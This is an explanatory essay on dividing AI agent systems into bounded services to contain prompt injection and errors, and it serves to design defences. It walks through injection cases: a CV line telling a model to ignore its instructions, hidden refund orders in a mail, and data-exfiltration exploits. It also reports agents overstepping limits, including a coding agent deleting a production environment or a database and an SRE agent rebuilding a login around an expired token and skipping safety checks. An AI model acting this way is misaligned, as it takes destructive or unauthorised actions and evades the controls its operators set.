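# Dividing agentic AI systems into bounded services: what the division contains and where it fails

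## What bounded contexts are and what they are meant to contain

A bounded context is a part of a software system within which one set of terms and rules holds. Software engineers use bounded contexts to divide large programs according to the kinds of work an organisation does. The code for refunds, for example, keeps its own data and definitions and communicates with the code for shipping through a small declared interface. Designers now divide systems of AI agents in the same way, partly for the traditional reason that small parts are easier to understand and change. They also hope to keep damage from spreading beyond one agent if an attacker takes control of it or an error makes it malfunction.

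Engineers call everything that a part's failure or misuse can harm its blast radius. It isn't obvious that bounded contexts keep the blast radius small, because Eric Evans, the software designer who named them, was working on a different problem.

### A shop and its customers

Suppose an online shop runs one AI agent. An agent is a program in which a trained neural network, such as a large language model, repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. Most actions are calls to tools, which are ordinary functions such as "look up this order" or "send this message". The shop's agent reads customers' mail, changes orders, pays refunds and sends mail. It is a monolith, a system built and run as one unit, so any part of it can use all its data and powers.

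The shop's business has several subdomains, or distinct parts of what an organisation does, such as sales and customer support. People in different subdomains use the same words differently. Sales staff use "customer" for anyone who has bought something or might, while support staff use it for someone with an open problem. *Microservices* (Lewis and Fowler, 2014) points out that some customers in the sales view may not appear in the support view at all, and that the two views may share attributes whose meanings differ slightly. For example, "address" might mean where to send the parcel in sales and where to send the reply in support. A programmer who assumes that each word has one meaning everywhere could ship a parcel to an old contact address, or delete a buyer's purchase history because a support case has closed.

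The remedy is to give each subdomain its own domain model instead of looking for a single definition. A domain model is the set of concepts and rules that software uses to represent a subdomain, and each one applies within its own bounded context. Where sales and support exchange information, code translates between their models.

People often confuse bounded contexts with services. A bounded context concerns what words mean, whereas a service is a program that runs as its own process. The operating system keeps the service's memory separate from that of other programs, which can reach the service only by sending it requests. The two kinds of boundary often coincide, but a team can also draw clean bounded contexts inside a monolith, and Lewis and Fowler consider the exercise useful there too.

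### Where the ideas came from

In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divided a small indexing program into modules in two ways. The program reads lines of text and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order, so that "pay the refund" also appears as "the refund pay" and "refund pay the". The first division follows the flowchart, with separate modules to read the input, make the rotations, sort them and print them, and a fifth to run the others in sequence. Parnas thought most programmers would choose something like it. In the second division, each module hides a design decision from the others. For example, only one module contains the details of how the lines are stored in memory, and the rest call its functions to get a character.

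Parnas then listed decisions that programmers were likely to revise and looked at how many modules each revision would affect. If they stopped keeping all the lines in memory at once, for example, they would have to change every module in the first division but only one in the second.

Parnas called this principle information hiding. The expected benefits were that groups could work separately, that they could change one module drastically without touching others, and that a reader could study the system one piece at a time. None of these concerns what happens when a running module goes wrong. The boundaries are for programmers and may not exist in the running program. Parnas remarks that programs built by the two divisions could be identical after assembly, and for speed he suggests a tool that merges the modules so thoroughly that the separation may not be clear in the final code.

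Evans applied a similar discipline to vocabulary in his 2003 book *Domain-Driven Design*. His later summary, *Domain-Driven Design Reference* (Evans, 2015), describes a bounded context as a boundary "within which a particular model is defined and applicable", where "model" means a domain model. The boundary typically surrounds a subsystem or one team's work. Evans argues that every large project ends up with several domain models, because its users have different jobs or its teams fail to talk. He also argues that software becomes buggy and hard to understand when programmers combine code based on different models. He advises teams to name each context, keep terms strictly consistent inside it, and map the points of contact between contexts, with an explicit translation at each.

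*Bounded Context* (Fowler, 2014) gives the example of an electricity company where "meter" could mean the connection between the grid and a location, the connection between the grid and a customer, or the physical device. Staff could talk to each other despite the ambiguity, but software needs the word to have one exact meaning.

The bounded context later inspired microservices, according to O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Microservices Architecture*, which credits the March 2014 article by Lewis and Fowler with popularising the name. An application in this style is a suite of small services, each built around something the business does and preferably with its own database. Each service runs in its own process, so the boundary now exists while the program runs. The main motive was still to make change easier, since a team can replace one service without rebuilding the whole application. Lewis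 and Fowler warned that boundaries are hard to place well and harder to move once the parts communicate over a network, and that a poor division shifts complexity from the components to the connections between them, where it is less visible.

### What a boundary of meaning leaves open

A component here is one agent or service in a divided system, with its own task, data and permissions. Engineers call a system loosely coupled when a change to one component requires little change in the others and a fault in one has little effect on the others. A system can have one of these properties without the other. Parnas and Evans give good arguments about change and meaning, but containing faults takes additional work.

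Suppose the shop's programmers give refunds their own bounded context and define "refund" carefully, but leave the refund code in the same process as the support code, with the same database account. A fault in the support code can still overwrite the payment records, even though the terms are now clear. Even the pattern Evans calls an anticorruption layer protects concepts, despite its name. It translates another system's terms into one's own to keep that system's concepts out of one's model, and it doesn't stop a fraudulent refund request that is correctly phrased.

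To contain faults, the programmers need separate processes, so that a crash in the support code leaves refunds running. They also need separate data, so that the support code cannot reach the payment records, and separate permissions, so that the payment provider rejects requests from support. The rest of the shop also has to cope when the refunds service does not respond. Lewis and Fowler count this requirement as a disadvantage of services compared with a monolith, because any call may fail and the caller has to handle the failure gracefully. They report that Netflix deliberately caused failures of services and even of whole datacentres during the working day to test whether its applications would recover.

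The failure they describe is mostly that of a service becoming unavailable, which monitoring can detect and a restart may fix. With agents, the main concern is a misled component, one whose learned model is acting on an attacker's instruction or on its own serious error. Such a component can look healthy from the outside because it may still answer promptly and in the right format.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary service

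*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of hardware protections for agents, examines whether securing agents reduces to securing cloud services. Much of cloud security does carry over, because agents run in the same kinds of container, hold credentials and exchange messages with other programs. But the programmers of an ordinary service decide in advance what it will do with each input. An engineer can read the code of a refund service and work out which calls it makes and under what conditions. An agent chooses its calls at run time, based on the text in its context. The engineer can list the agent's tools, and so the calls it could make, but can't tell from the code which calls it will make.

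The learned model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's mail and the results of earlier tool calls as text in one prompt, and part of that text may come from strangers. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in the data an agent reads, so that the agent wrongly obeys them. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the system hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

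Forough and colleagues somewhat overstate the contrast when they describe a microservice's behaviour as fully determined at compile time, because ordinary services can also confuse data with instructions. For nearly thirty years attackers have typed database commands into web forms and had the database run them, which is the SQL injection of David C's title. Programmers can prevent this by passing the form's contents to the database as a parameter, which the database engine can't interpret as a command, whatever it contains. Learned models have no equivalent protection. Training, filters and markers around untrusted text make an attack harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and tells designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

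Attackers can exploit this in deployed products. Forough and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user.

David C's rule is that the impact of prompt injection is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. One email from a stranger could make the shop's single agent cancel orders, pay refunds that nobody is owed, and write to every customer in the shop's name.

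### The containment claim and its assumptions

The case for dividing the agent rests on the claim that a misled component can cause harm only through the data it can reach, the actions its permissions allow, and what other components do in response to its messages. Designers tend to forget the harm done through other components, although it can be the largest part.

The claim depends on four assumptions.

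1. Something enforces the boundaries. An enforcement point is ordinary code outside the learned model that permits or refuses each action. A sentence in the prompt that forbids an agent to pay refunds doesn't qualify, because the attacker's text competes with it inside the same model.
2. The interfaces are narrow. If the refunds component accepts only an order number and a reason from a short list, a misled support component can send it a false request but cannot forward the attacker's own words. If it accepts free text, the injection can travel on to the next learned model.
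3. The components share little state. Hidden state is information that a component carries or shares that its declared interface does not show, such as memory or cached computation. Two agents that may not send each other messages can still affect each other if one writes notes that the other later reads.
4. The causes of failure differ between components. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components from one shared cause, and an obvious candidate is a learned model that all of them run on.

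Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which over 75% of adversarially crafted shell commands (direct commands to the operating system) ran successfully against agents without runtime isolation. The figure covers only unprotected agents, so it gives a reason to enforce boundaries but does not show how much enforcement helps.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical attack that spreads between an organisation's agents. One agent sorts support tickets, and others handle billing and refunds. The organisation adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without a thorough review and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises that component. The support agent keeps relying on old authorisation decisions that nobody rechecks, and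 because little separates the agents' environments, the attacker moves on to billing and refunds. Dividing the work between agents did not contain the attack because the boundaries were not enforced. Since the case is hypothetical, it is not evidence of how often such attacks happen.

The agencies still recommend dividing agentic systems, with separate agents for different functions, strict controls on each handoff between them, and isolation to limit how far damage can spread. They also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Using an agent to pay out money arguably goes against that advice, however well designers divide the system.

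### The argument for structural enforcement

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) built their survey of agent security research through June 2026, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, around the first assumption. They argue that agents become safer when boundaries are explicit and "enforced structurally, rather than left to prompt instructions alone". In their view, prompt injection, tool misuse and the poisoning of an agent's memory often share one structural cause: something crosses an interface and gains a status it should not have, as when a customer's email enters as data and is then treated as a command.

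They sort the literature by the boundary where this first happens. The five boundaries are between the user and the agent, the agent and its tools, the agent's decisions and their execution, one agent and another, and the whole system and its environment, which includes web pages, documents and mail.

The survey also gives a definition that a designer can apply. Each interface *i* has a contract

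Γᵢ = (Tᵢ, Aᵢ, Cᵢ, Sᵢ)

which sets limits on trust, authority, capability and state. In plain terms, the contract fixes how far the receiving side may rely on what arrives, whether it may give orders, which powers it may call on, and what stored information it may touch. A transfer violates isolation only if it exceeds the contract, so crossing an interface is not unsafe in itself. When a chain of events leads to harm, the earliest interface whose contract failed is the primary boundary, and Jing and colleagues treat later failures as propagation. In the shop, a hidden instruction in a mail might lead the agent to look up an order and then to pay a refund. The money leaves at the last step, but the primary failure came at the first, when text from the environment gained the authority to give orders. A reviewer who examined only the payment would miss it.

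This account of how the failures relate is persuasive, and it fits David C's explanation of why a rule in a prompt is weak. But it classifies other people's work and contains no experiment comparing structural enforcement with prompting. The evidence is also thinner on the topics that matter most for a divided system. Jing and colleagues rate research on isolation between agents, recovery of stored state and spread across boundaries as less systematic than research on attacks through users and the environment. They add that the field has no stable abstractions for authority, trust and privilege across whole workflows. Their own contract uses two of those terms, so for now it probably works better as a reviewer's checklist than as something a program can verify.

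Another limit of the contract is that it governs only what passes between components. Two components can share a weakness from the start without violating it, so the fourth assumption needs its own argument.

### The shop after division

The shop's designers plan to replace the single agent with four components.

| Component | Task | Main data | Effect on the outside world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Reads customers' mail and works out what they want | Correspondence and open cases | None directly; sends requests to the other three |
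| Orders | Looks up and changes orders | Order records | Changes what the shop ships |
| Refunds | Decides on refunds and pays them | Payment records | Moves money |
| Notices | Writes and sends mail to customers | Contact addresses | Sends messages in the shop's name |

Suppose an email complains about a late parcel and also contains, in white text on a white background, an instruction to refund the sender's last ten orders. The single agent has every tool it needs to comply. After the division, Support reads the email but can't pay anyone, though if misled it can still ask Refunds for the ten refunds. If Refunds pays whatever Support requests, the division doesn't prevent the theft. If ordinary code in Refunds checks each request against the payment records, it can refuse orders that the shop has already refunded or that fall outside its rules, but it would still pay for any that qualified.

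## Choosing where to divide the system

The shop's four components follow its subdomains, and a designer could have copied them from an organisation chart. This division is a reasonable first draft, but it ignores what an attacker could do with each component. A fuller procedure is to take an inventory, group the entries by subdomain, and then check what damage each group could do.

### Tasks, data and actions nobody can undo

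The designer lists every task, the data it needs, and whether anyone can reverse the result. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

| Task | Data needed | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read and sort customers' mail | Correspondence, open cases | Nothing to undo |
| Look up an order | Order records | Nothing to undo |
| Change an order | Order records | Until the parcel leaves |
| Pay a refund | Payment records | Rarely, once the money has arrived |
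| Write to a customer | Contact addresses | No |

A purely linguistic analysis would leave out the last column, but it often determines where a boundary is worth adding. *Agentic Systems Do Not Fix Weak Service Boundaries*, a developer's essay, argues that the right boundary depends on the consequences of a mistake, which is an inconvenience in a support note but an incident in production configuration. The essay recommends giving agents separate tools for reading and writing.

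The inventory should also record limits enforced only by the screens staff use now. In the essay's example, a refund form offers refunds only for settled payments, caps the amount at the original price, blocks duplicates and requires a manager's approval for large sums. An agent with a tool that takes a customer number and an amount bypasses these limits unless programmers move them into the service behind the tool.

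Next the designer groups the tasks by subdomain. Fowler observes in *Bounded Context* that human culture usually determines the boundaries, because a new domain model is needed when the language changes. The designer therefore looks for words that different groups use differently. For example, warehouse staff use "return" to mean a parcel coming back, while payments staff use it to mean money going out. This difference is a good reason to keep orders and refunds separate.

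### When meaning and danger disagree

In many shops, the people who answer customers also grant refunds. They share a manager, a vocabulary and a screen, so a designer could sensibly put both jobs in one "customer service" context. If a single agent does both, it reads mail from anyone and pays out money, so an instruction hidden in a message can reach the payment tool without crossing any boundary. Dividing the system by meaning is sound here, but it leaves the system as exposed to refund fraud as if it were undivided.

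Dividing a system only by how much damage each task could do can group tasks from different parts of the business. Looking up stock and looking up a customer's past purchases both change nothing, so a designer using this rule might put them in the same component. That component would then have to handle both the warehouse's terminology and the sales team's.

In *Rediscovering Domain-Driven Design, one MCP server at a time*, Traub treats dividing a system by domain and dividing it by how far a failure can spread as nearly the same. The article concerns servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. Engineers on a forum had advised each other to "separate by blast radius", and Traub recognises this as bounded context design. A reader, Mykola Kondratiuk, objected in the comments that domain-driven design starts from where ownership lies, while security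 starts from how far a failure can spread. In Kondratiuk's view, a designer who begins with the domain ends up defending design decisions instead of working out what could fail. Traub answered that the two approaches often go hand in hand.

Kondratiuk is right about the customer service case, but the shop doesn't have to choose between a shared vocabulary and separate permissions, because a bounded context can contain several components. The shop can run the mail reader and the refund payer as separate components with separate permissions, so the mail reader cannot pay anyone. Both use the same definitions of "case" and "refund", so nobody has to write translation code. In general, it works to draw contexts by meaning first and then divide them into components by risk.

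### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers need some test for when a group of capabilities is too dangerous. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it away.

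Each ingredient is broader than it sounds. Email counts as untrusted content because an attacker can write to the agent. External communication includes fetching a web page, loading an image or offering the user a link to click. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which combined all three. An attacker could file a public issue containing instructions that, when the agent read them, could make it copy material from private code into a public pull request. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", also distrusts products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, because that rate is inadequate in web security.

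The trifecta is about stolen data. A fraudulent refund needs no data to leave the shop, so it escapes the definition. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and widens the third ingredient. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
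- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three without a fresh context window, the agent should not run autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the designer must provide another reliable way to validate them. An agent may also change its combination during a session, as long as it does not switch back. For example, it could browse the web, then lose its outward connection before it opens internal systems.

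Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant reads the web and holds a user's private information [AB], so the user confirms every booking. A research assistant browses and fills in forms freely [AC], but in an isolated browser without the user's logins. A coding agent changes production systems [BC] and reads only material that has been filtered by author.

The shop's original agent plainly has all three properties. Its four successors do better, though not automatically:

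| Component | [A] Untrusted input | [B] Sensitive access | [C] Outward action | What the designer should remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Customers' mail | Correspondence, open cases | Only by asking other components | Any direct way to send or pay |
| Orders | Delivery notes typed by customers | Order records | Changes shipments | Delivery notes from the learned model's prompt |
| Refunds | Support's requests, if they contain free text | Payment records | Moves money | Free text |
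| Notices | Passages copied from customers' mail | Contact addresses | Sends mail | Copied passages, or the freedom to send without approval |

The Orders row is easy to overlook. Nobody thinks of an order database as a stranger's mail, but customers typed part of it.

Checking each component separately is still not enough. Willison later described an attack that PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's programming tool Antigravity. Instructions hidden on a web page in one-pixel type led Google's Gemini model to gather credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send a subagent, a helper with its own browser, to a malicious site with the data. A reviewer who checked only the browser subagent might have found nothing wrong. Meta likewise tells designers to break the whole chain from [A] through [B] to [C], and in a divided system that chain can run through several components.

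In the shop, the chain runs from Support to Refunds, so Refunds needs its own check against the payment records as well as a narrow interface.

The rule is a coarse filter. Meta warns that it doesn't address agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may blindly click through a warning. It also doesn't measure how much damage an agent could do. A coding agent with only [B] and [C] can still wreck a production database by accident, while an agent with all three properties might control only a lunch calendar. The designer therefore still needs the inventory's last column.

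### Distributed monoliths

Dividing a system in the wrong places can produce a distributed monolith, whose parts run and deploy separately but have to change or fail together. Traub recalls that many teams built these in the 2010s by splitting monoliths without finding real boundaries, so they took on the complexity of operating a distributed system without getting the benefits.

Suppose the shop wants to accept a new refund reason, "damaged in transit". If Support needs a new prompt, Refunds a new rule, Notices a new template and Orders a new replacement option, and all four changes must go live together, then the shop still has one system, deployed in four parts. A failure in one service can also stop another. If Support waits for an answer from Refunds before it opens the next email, an outage at the payment provider stops all correspondence.

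Teams can measure this. arc42, a project that publishes templates for documenting software architecture, gives example targets for a system of microservices over a rolling 90 days:

- At least 85% of production changes affect one service only, and none affects more than two.
- No service reads another's database directly or depends on its internal code.
- A change to an interface forces code changes in at most two of the services that use it, in 95% of cases.
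- The team can deploy or roll back a single service within 15 minutes, again in 95% of cases, without redeploying the others.

With 40 changes in the period, at least 34 would each have to stay inside one component. The thresholds are illustrations rather than research findings, so a team should probably pay more attention to the trend than to the difference between 85% and 80%. A team that runs agents should also count edits to prompts and tool descriptions as changes, because they alter what an agent does, just as code edits do. These targets cover only changes, so to find components that fail together, the team has to stop each one in turn and see what else stops.

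A related mistake is to let one coordinating layer accumulate the permissions, the state and every rule for exceptions. *Agentic Systems Do Not Fix Weak Service Boundaries* calls this an agentic monolith. If the shop added a coordinator that could call every tool in the other four components, an attacker who misled the coordinator would gain the powers the original agent had.

### What dividing costs

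Even a clean division adds risks. Every handoff is another call that can time out, and a component that retries a refund without knowing whether the first attempt succeeded may pay twice. Four components that can all write to each other have 12 one-way channels, and eight have 56. Each channel is a possible route for an attack. An agent may also skip a check because it expects another agent to do it.

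Components also lose context, because each one sees only what the others pass on. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) bases a theoretical argument on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about the original. For example, a summary of a customer's email can at best preserve what mattered in it. In the paper's experiments, a single agent consistently matched or beat teams of agents on questions that require several linked steps when both had the same reasoning budget.

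*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with five architectures on six benchmarks (one model was unavailable for two of them). The benchmarks cover web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office tasks, software repair and command-line work. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and each trial had a similar budget, about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average.

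In the independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. Agents in the decentralised teams debated as peers, and the hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some conversation between peers.

| Architecture | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Trace-level error factor |
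|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The error factor in the last column measures the extra computational work that arises from coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimate from the tokens in the execution logs. It does not mean that independent teams make 17 times as many mistakes. Kim and colleagues report that teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents, and the average success rates in the table give ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. The error factor also had no significant effect of its own on performance in their regression. These results suggest that a central check contains errors better than no check, but that a centralised team takes roughly four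 times as many turns as a single agent for about the same success rate.

The results behind these averages varied widely by task. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because separate agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On Minecraft planning, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, centralised teams 28.2% and independent teams 17.0%. A single agent can craft a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and used its budget on messages.

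Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. This result gave the journal version its title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). The threshold is a rule of thumb, since the effect is not statistically significant when the analysis accounts for results clustering by benchmark. If it holds, better models weaken the performance case for using multiple agents. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are already more than a year old.

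*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) tested the 45% rule on work much like the shop's. In about 7,950 conversations, simulated customers contacted an airline, a retailer or a telecom company. In the multi-agent team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent had sole use of the company's tools, and a third agent advised on policy. All three ran on the same model as the single agent they were compared with. The team did worse in 12 of the 13 valid pairings of model and company and tied in the other. It cost 1.4 to 3.1 times as much as the single agent.

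Replacing a single agent with a team didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. This is the most important result for a designer who hopes a second agent will catch the first one's errors. Single agents made such changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, a difference that chance could explain. Teams failed to make a necessary change in 268 conversations, compared with 126 for single agents.

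Two features of the experiment put the team at a disadvantage. First, the orchestrator never saw the definitions of the tools it gave orders about, and the database agent executed only a quarter of its write orders exactly as issued. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the share rose to 13 of 18, but they did not repeat the main experiment. Second, the experiment limited tokens, and conversations that ran out of them accounted for 74% of the average loss. Yang and Shi removed the limit for three pairings, but the team at best tied, in one case using 5.5 times as many tokens. The result therefore probably overstates the penalty for a well-built division, but some penalty probably remains.

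Discussion between agents can turn correct answers into wrong ones. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 throughout. Overall, one team scored 3 percentage points higher than the single agent, and the other five scored 1.7 to 8.8 points lower. In a sample of 371 arithmetic problems, one team's discussion made 36 correct answers wrong and corrected 6 wrong ones.

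Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple formula for when this happens. Let *c* be the chance that a round of discussion corrects an agent's wrong answer, and *s* the chance that it spoils a right one. If both stay constant, discussion lowers accuracy whenever the agents start above

p* = c / (c + s)

With *c* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%, and agents that start at 90% drop to 84% after one round. *PACE* also audits nine studies and finds that many reported gains came from extra computation. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt by one agent, the team's advantage disappeared once the agent could make several attempts and combine them, for instance by majority vote.

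Some evidence favours dividing work among agents. In Fu and colleagues' single run of GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks with tools, one team solved 46.7% of the tasks and the lone agent 37.6%. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* forecasts that longer tasks will make parallel work too valuable to ignore. The benefit of adding agents also depends on how the team is designed. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that teams running on one model improved and then declined as they grew towards eight agents, while the agents in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) kept improving up to 128 by posting findings to a common datastore. A failing agent that posted nothing did that group little harm, but a misled agent might post falsehoods for the others to read.

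These comparisons measure how much accuracy is lost and how much expense is added when a system is divided, but they don't measure protection against an attacker. The reduction in blast radius has to justify the lost accuracy and added expense. The shop shouldn't expect its four components to answer customers better than one agent did.

### When to leave the system whole

A single agent is probably the better choice if any of these holds:

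- It lacks one of the three properties, or the designer can remove one without splitting it. An assistant that answers staff questions from in-house manuals reads nothing from strangers.
- Everything it does is cheap to reverse.
- The parts would all need the same data and credentials, so that any one of them could do as much harm as the whole.
- Each step depends on nearly everything that came before, as in the Minecraft tasks, or past changes show that the proposed parts always change together.
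- Nobody will enforce or maintain the boundaries, in which case the division only adds interfaces.

Taking the dangerous tool away from the first agent is a simpler remedy than adding a second one. A shop that pays five refunds a week can keep its single agent, remove the payment tool and let a clerk make the payments. At several hundred refunds a day, the clerk will start approving requests without reading them, and a separate Refunds component becomes worth adding.

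## Giving each component its own permissions

A separate Refunds component protects the shop only if the other components can't use its payment account. If Support and Refunds log in to the payment provider with the same key, a misled Support can pay the attacker without going through Refunds. Each component therefore needs its own permissions, and code outside the learned model has to enforce them.

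### Least privilege and inherited permissions

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. The principle limits accidents as well as attacks, since a program can't delete by mistake what it has no permission to delete.

Agents often don't get their own permissions, because the easiest way to set one up is to run it under the user's account. An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is the best-known case, although Amazon disputes the story. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the original report in the Financial Times, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system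 that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to the newspaper, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same result. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one region, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The newspaper had also reported a second outage involving another AI tool, but Amazon says the claim that a second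 event affected AWS is entirely false.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about the mechanism. In both accounts, the agent could delete the environment because the role it worked under allowed it. Amazon is right that a person with that role might have done the same. But organisations give engineers broad permissions partly because they trust them to know when not to use them, and an agent doesn't merit that trust just because it has the same permissions. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

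In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) reports a similar but smaller loss. The engineer Alexey Grigorev let Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, carry out changes to a website from start to finish. Because of a setup error on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for duplicates that were safe to remove and erased a database containing years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. Running the agent from an account without permission to delete the live database would have prevented the loss.

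### The shop's permission table

The shop's designers start by giving each component its own identity, an account that other systems can recognise. The payment provider can then accept requests from Refunds and refuse them from Support, and the logs record which component did what. Next, the designers list what each identity may do in a table, and the enforcement point refuses everything else.

| Component | May read | May do | Limits |
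|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Correspondence, open cases | Open and close cases; send requests to the other components | Requests concern only the customer who wrote |
| Orders | Order records | Change or cancel an order | Only until the parcel leaves |
| Refunds | Payment records | Pay a refund | To the original payment method; never more than the customer paid; at most $5,000 a day in total |
| Notices | Contact addresses | Send mail | Only to the address on file; standard templates, unless a person approves the text |

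The daily ceiling limits the loss if every other check on Refunds fails. If the shop usually refunds about $3,000 a day, a ceiling of $5,000 will seldom delay an honest customer. An attacker who completely misleads Refunds can take up to $5,000 a day until someone notices. The ceiling also creates a smaller risk, because an attacker could use it up on purpose and leave honest customers waiting until the next day. An alert at $4,000 would give staff a chance to investigate.

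A ceiling like this is easy to get wrong in code. A check on each payment alone would allow a hundred refunds of $50 and then a hundred more, so the enforcement point has to keep a running total and reserve the money before it pays. Suppose Refunds has paid $4,500 and two requests for $400 arrive together. Each would bring the total to $4,900, so without a reservation both could pass the check before the program records either one, and the shop would pay out $5,300.

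### Credentials the agent never holds

A component proves its identity with a credential, such as a key or a token. Ordinary keys work until someone revokes them, so a stolen key can remain usable for months. Short-lived tokens expire within minutes or hours. Microsoft's experience with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services, suggests that a short lifetime isn't enough if the agent can reach the system that issues the tokens.

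Microsoft published an account of the agent's first year in production in August 2026, *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, by the engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal. They describe four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

- The agent's token for GitHub expired during an early test. The agent read the source code of the program that was running it, reconstructed the login procedure, prompted a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens for reuse.
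- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The image was a test, but it could have held a customer's data.
- The agent found a secret in a customer's code, quoted it in its findings, and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.
- The agent had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent recalled a similar case where shutting down had been safe and went ahead.

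Microsoft then separated the parts. The program that runs the learned model and sets policy stays in a trusted environment. Tools, and any code the model writes, run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can freely install packages and start programs inside the microVM, but it can't read or change the policy code, and outgoing connections fail unless the policy permits them.

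The tools in the microVM still have to log in to other services. When a tool asks for a credential, it receives a handle, a string that is useless outside Microsoft's system. When the tool's request to a service leaves the microVM, a proxy checks the handle and replaces it with a real, short-lived credential. Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation, so a handle for adding code to one repository can't be used on another repository. Mehta and Agarwal explain that a list of permitted destinations wouldn't be enough, because a thief may want to use the stolen credential at GitHub or Azure, which the agent has to reach anyway.

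In the shop, the payment provider's key would stay with the enforcement point in the same way. The refunds component would receive a handle valid only for one payment of $40 on one order, so an attacker who copied it would gain almost nothing.

Handles don't help when an authorised action is wrong, as in the shutdown incident. Currently, the agent may read freely, but a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. Mehta and Agarwal consider this safe but blunt, since restarting a test machine needs the same approval as restarting a critical one. They are building a separate guard that weighs the operation, its target and the evidence for it. If a safety check were missing, the guard would send the decision to a person. They call this the least settled part of the design.

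Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* explains that each agent has its own managed identity, and that the customer limits its access by giving it either a read-only or a privileged level. A read-only agent has to request temporary elevation when it needs to act.

The new design has had flaws too. The agent could still perform an action blocked in one tool by using another route that skipped the check, and an outside tool server could quietly change what its tools did after Microsoft had approved it. The filter that removes secrets from tool results before the learned model reads them is still in an internal pilot. The article gives no attack success rates, so it is better evidence of how agents get around weak controls than of how well the new controls work.

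### The confused deputy

People with different permissions may share one Azure SRE Agent, so Microsoft has a rule that the environment may narrow a caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. Otherwise someone with few permissions could use the agent's.

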